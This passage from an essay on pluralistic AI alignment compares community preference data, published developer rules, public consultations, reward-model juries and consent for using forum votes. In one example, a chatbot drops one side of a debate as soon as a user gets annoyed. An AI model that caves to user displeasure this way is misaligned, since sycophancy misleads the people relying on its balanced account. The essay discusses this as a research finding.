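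Using one model for every viewpoint may also produce false agreement. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) reports that simulated policy debates reached less artificial consensus when a different language model represented each perspective. But even with separate models, a community's view may not reach the user if the large model writes the final answer. Feng and colleagues found that only about half of the community models' comments left any trace in the final answer, and that about a third of its sentences contained material none of those models had supplied.

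A user may also lose sight of the disagreement as a conversation continues. According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a system can cover many views across all its answers and still give in when a particular user objects. For example, a chatbot might explain both sides of the wedding question, then drop one as soon as the user gets annoyed.

Showing both sides leaves the choice to the user, which seems right for a question about a wedding because the decision is theirs. But it can't settle conflicts over what the model should do. A chatbot can describe the arguments for and against writing a sexual story, but it still has to write the story or refuse.

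Someone also has to decide which communities to include and where to draw the boundaries between them. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that hateful groups might want a model of their own, and say that anyone using the system should exclude models designed for malicious purposes. This is reasonable, but it is a value judgement that the system can't make by itself. The researchers also built one cultural model for each continent, so the same model represented people in India and Japan.

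### Rules written by developers

Developers already overrule voters at times, as Movva and colleagues did when they relabelled refusals in the LMArena data. If a company publishes its rules, outsiders can at least see what it intended.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, *Claude's Constitution*. The company calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. Anthropic wants Claude to be tactful without being dishonest, to avoid flattery, and to express only as much confidence as the evidence supports. On contested political and moral questions, Claude should normally give balanced information in neutral language and keep its own opinion to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

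Guo and Wolfe (2026) write in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules for conflicting instructions and sensitive topics, along with defaults for honesty, factuality, personality and style. Under the spec, models should take an objective point of view by default and describe the significant positions fairly. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it emphasised people's freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions, while keeping safeguards against real harm.

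No community in the preference data wants exactly what Anthropic's rule prescribes. Reddit voters tend to favour unqualified answers, which conflicts with matching confidence to evidence. PRISM participants disliked both definitive opinions and refusals to give one, so they might like only part of the rule.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of paid workers. This is an advantage over pooled votes. If B's members dislike how a chatbot handles family conflicts, they can point to a sentence in the principles and argue that the company should change it.

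Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to the constitution and promises to report where it falls short. OpenAI has built tests to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

General rules also leave many of the hard decisions open. A rule about balance on contested questions doesn't specify which questions are contested, or whether forgiveness deserves equal space when the mother was violent. Those decisions depend on judgement the model learned in training, partly from preference data. A community's votes can therefore still influence the answer in ways that people can't see by reading the rule.

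A written rule can settle how a chatbot behaves, but the main objection is that a company decides for people who never agreed to its authority. People who disagree with the rule have no vote on it. *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that the large providers design their models for use everywhere and so are not fully accountable to any particular country.

### Asking the people affected

Companies have tried asking the public. In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic recruited a demographically representative group of about 1,000 people to draft principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform for public consultation, and the organisers used the resulting principles to tune a model (*Positive Alignment*, 2026). This model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). But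 the participants chose the principles by majority, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the majority's choices then apply to everyone else.

OpenAI later surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some parts of the Model Spec that conflicted with their views. OpenAI kept the final decision, and *Positive Alignment* notes that the company rejected some proposals as too risky, including erotica and custom political content. Votes on LMArena suggest that many users would have welcomed the erotica. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that developers have explored democratic methods without meaningfully adopting them.

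The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, drafted a charter of 11 principles that drew on Swiss traditions such as direct democracy and privacy, then surveyed Swiss residents about it. *Apertus* (2025) reports high agreement with every principle, and strong disagreement in only 0.3% of responses. An LLM judge then used the charter to compare answers on controversial topics. The wide agreement is encouraging, but it may be easy to get for principles as general as supporting fair group decisions. People who approve of that principle can still disagree about a particular case, such as the wedding.

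A representative sample also gives small communities very little say. A survey of 1,000 people might include only a handful of regular r/AskHistorians readers, so the public could outvote them just as r/AskEngineers does in SHP. That may be fair when deciding how a general chatbot should behave, but the forum's members and moderators have a stronger claim to decide how a chatbot should answer questions on r/AskHistorians.

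#### Juries of reward models

One consultation also goes out of date. *Living constitutions* recommends that countries developing their own models keep revising the rules with public participation. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to do this with votes on individual answers. The developer trains a few shared scoring functions, then describes each person by the weight they give to each function:

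person's score = w₁ × score 1 + w₂ × score 2 + …

Adding a person requires learning only that person's weights, which Freedman did from 20 comparisons per person. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, the reward model for each person on a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Freedman tested the idea on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with moral outlooks specified by hand. Each jury had 30 members. When all 30 came from one century, the four voting rules usually picked the same answer. When the jury had equal numbers from each century, the answer depended much more on the rule. On questions about gender equality and marriage, two rules that rely on first choices, plurality and instant runoff, most often picked the 16th-century jury's favourite. Borda and Copeland most often picked the 20th-century jury's favourite. The 21st-century jury's favourite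 was not the most frequent pick under any of the four rules.

Freedman suggests regularly recruiting new jurors and dropping the earliest ones to keep the jury current. If people's values shift by at most δ between rounds of recruitment, and the jury keeps people from the last ω rounds, outdated views add at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the population, or 2δ with five rounds. Keeping more rounds makes the jury larger but includes older views.

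The experiment can't show how real people would vote, but the system has an important advantage over a pooled reward model, because anyone with access to the rankings can see who lost and whether another rule would have changed the result. But the developer still chooses the jurors, the candidate answers and the rule. For a forum, it would matter a great deal whether the jury came from its active voters, all its readers or the general public.

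#### Consent to the use of votes

None of these methods requires a developer to ask forum members for permission to use their votes. Reddit's licences are agreements between companies, and someone who upvoted a cooking tip may never have imagined that the vote could help train a chatbot.

Gerard and Volkova say that developers should at least be open about how they use a community's data, let people give feedback, and offer a way to opt out where feasible. For sensitive communities, such as mental health forums, they recommend consulting those affected before deploying a model. Their own study had ethics board approval and involved clinicians, but it used public posts without contacting the people who wrote them. They also suggest that learning from existing behaviour avoids the consent problems of asking members to label data. It does spare members a distressing task, but they acknowledge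 that acceptance does not amount to consent.

It is unclear who could consent on behalf of a forum. Moderators can speak for its rules, but members don't normally elect them. A vote among members would leave out people who only read, and the losing side's comments would still be in the data. Individuals also can't easily withdraw their upvotes and downvotes. Lin and Wei note that Reddit's developer interface gives only a comment's net score, so a developer can't subtract one person's vote. Reddit would have to do it.

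A whole community could refuse more easily, because a developer can delete every pair from one subreddit. But refusing can make the model worse for the community's own members. In the example of the two forums, if B withdrew its votes, the pooled model would learn only from A, and B's members who used it would get even more of the jokes they dislike.
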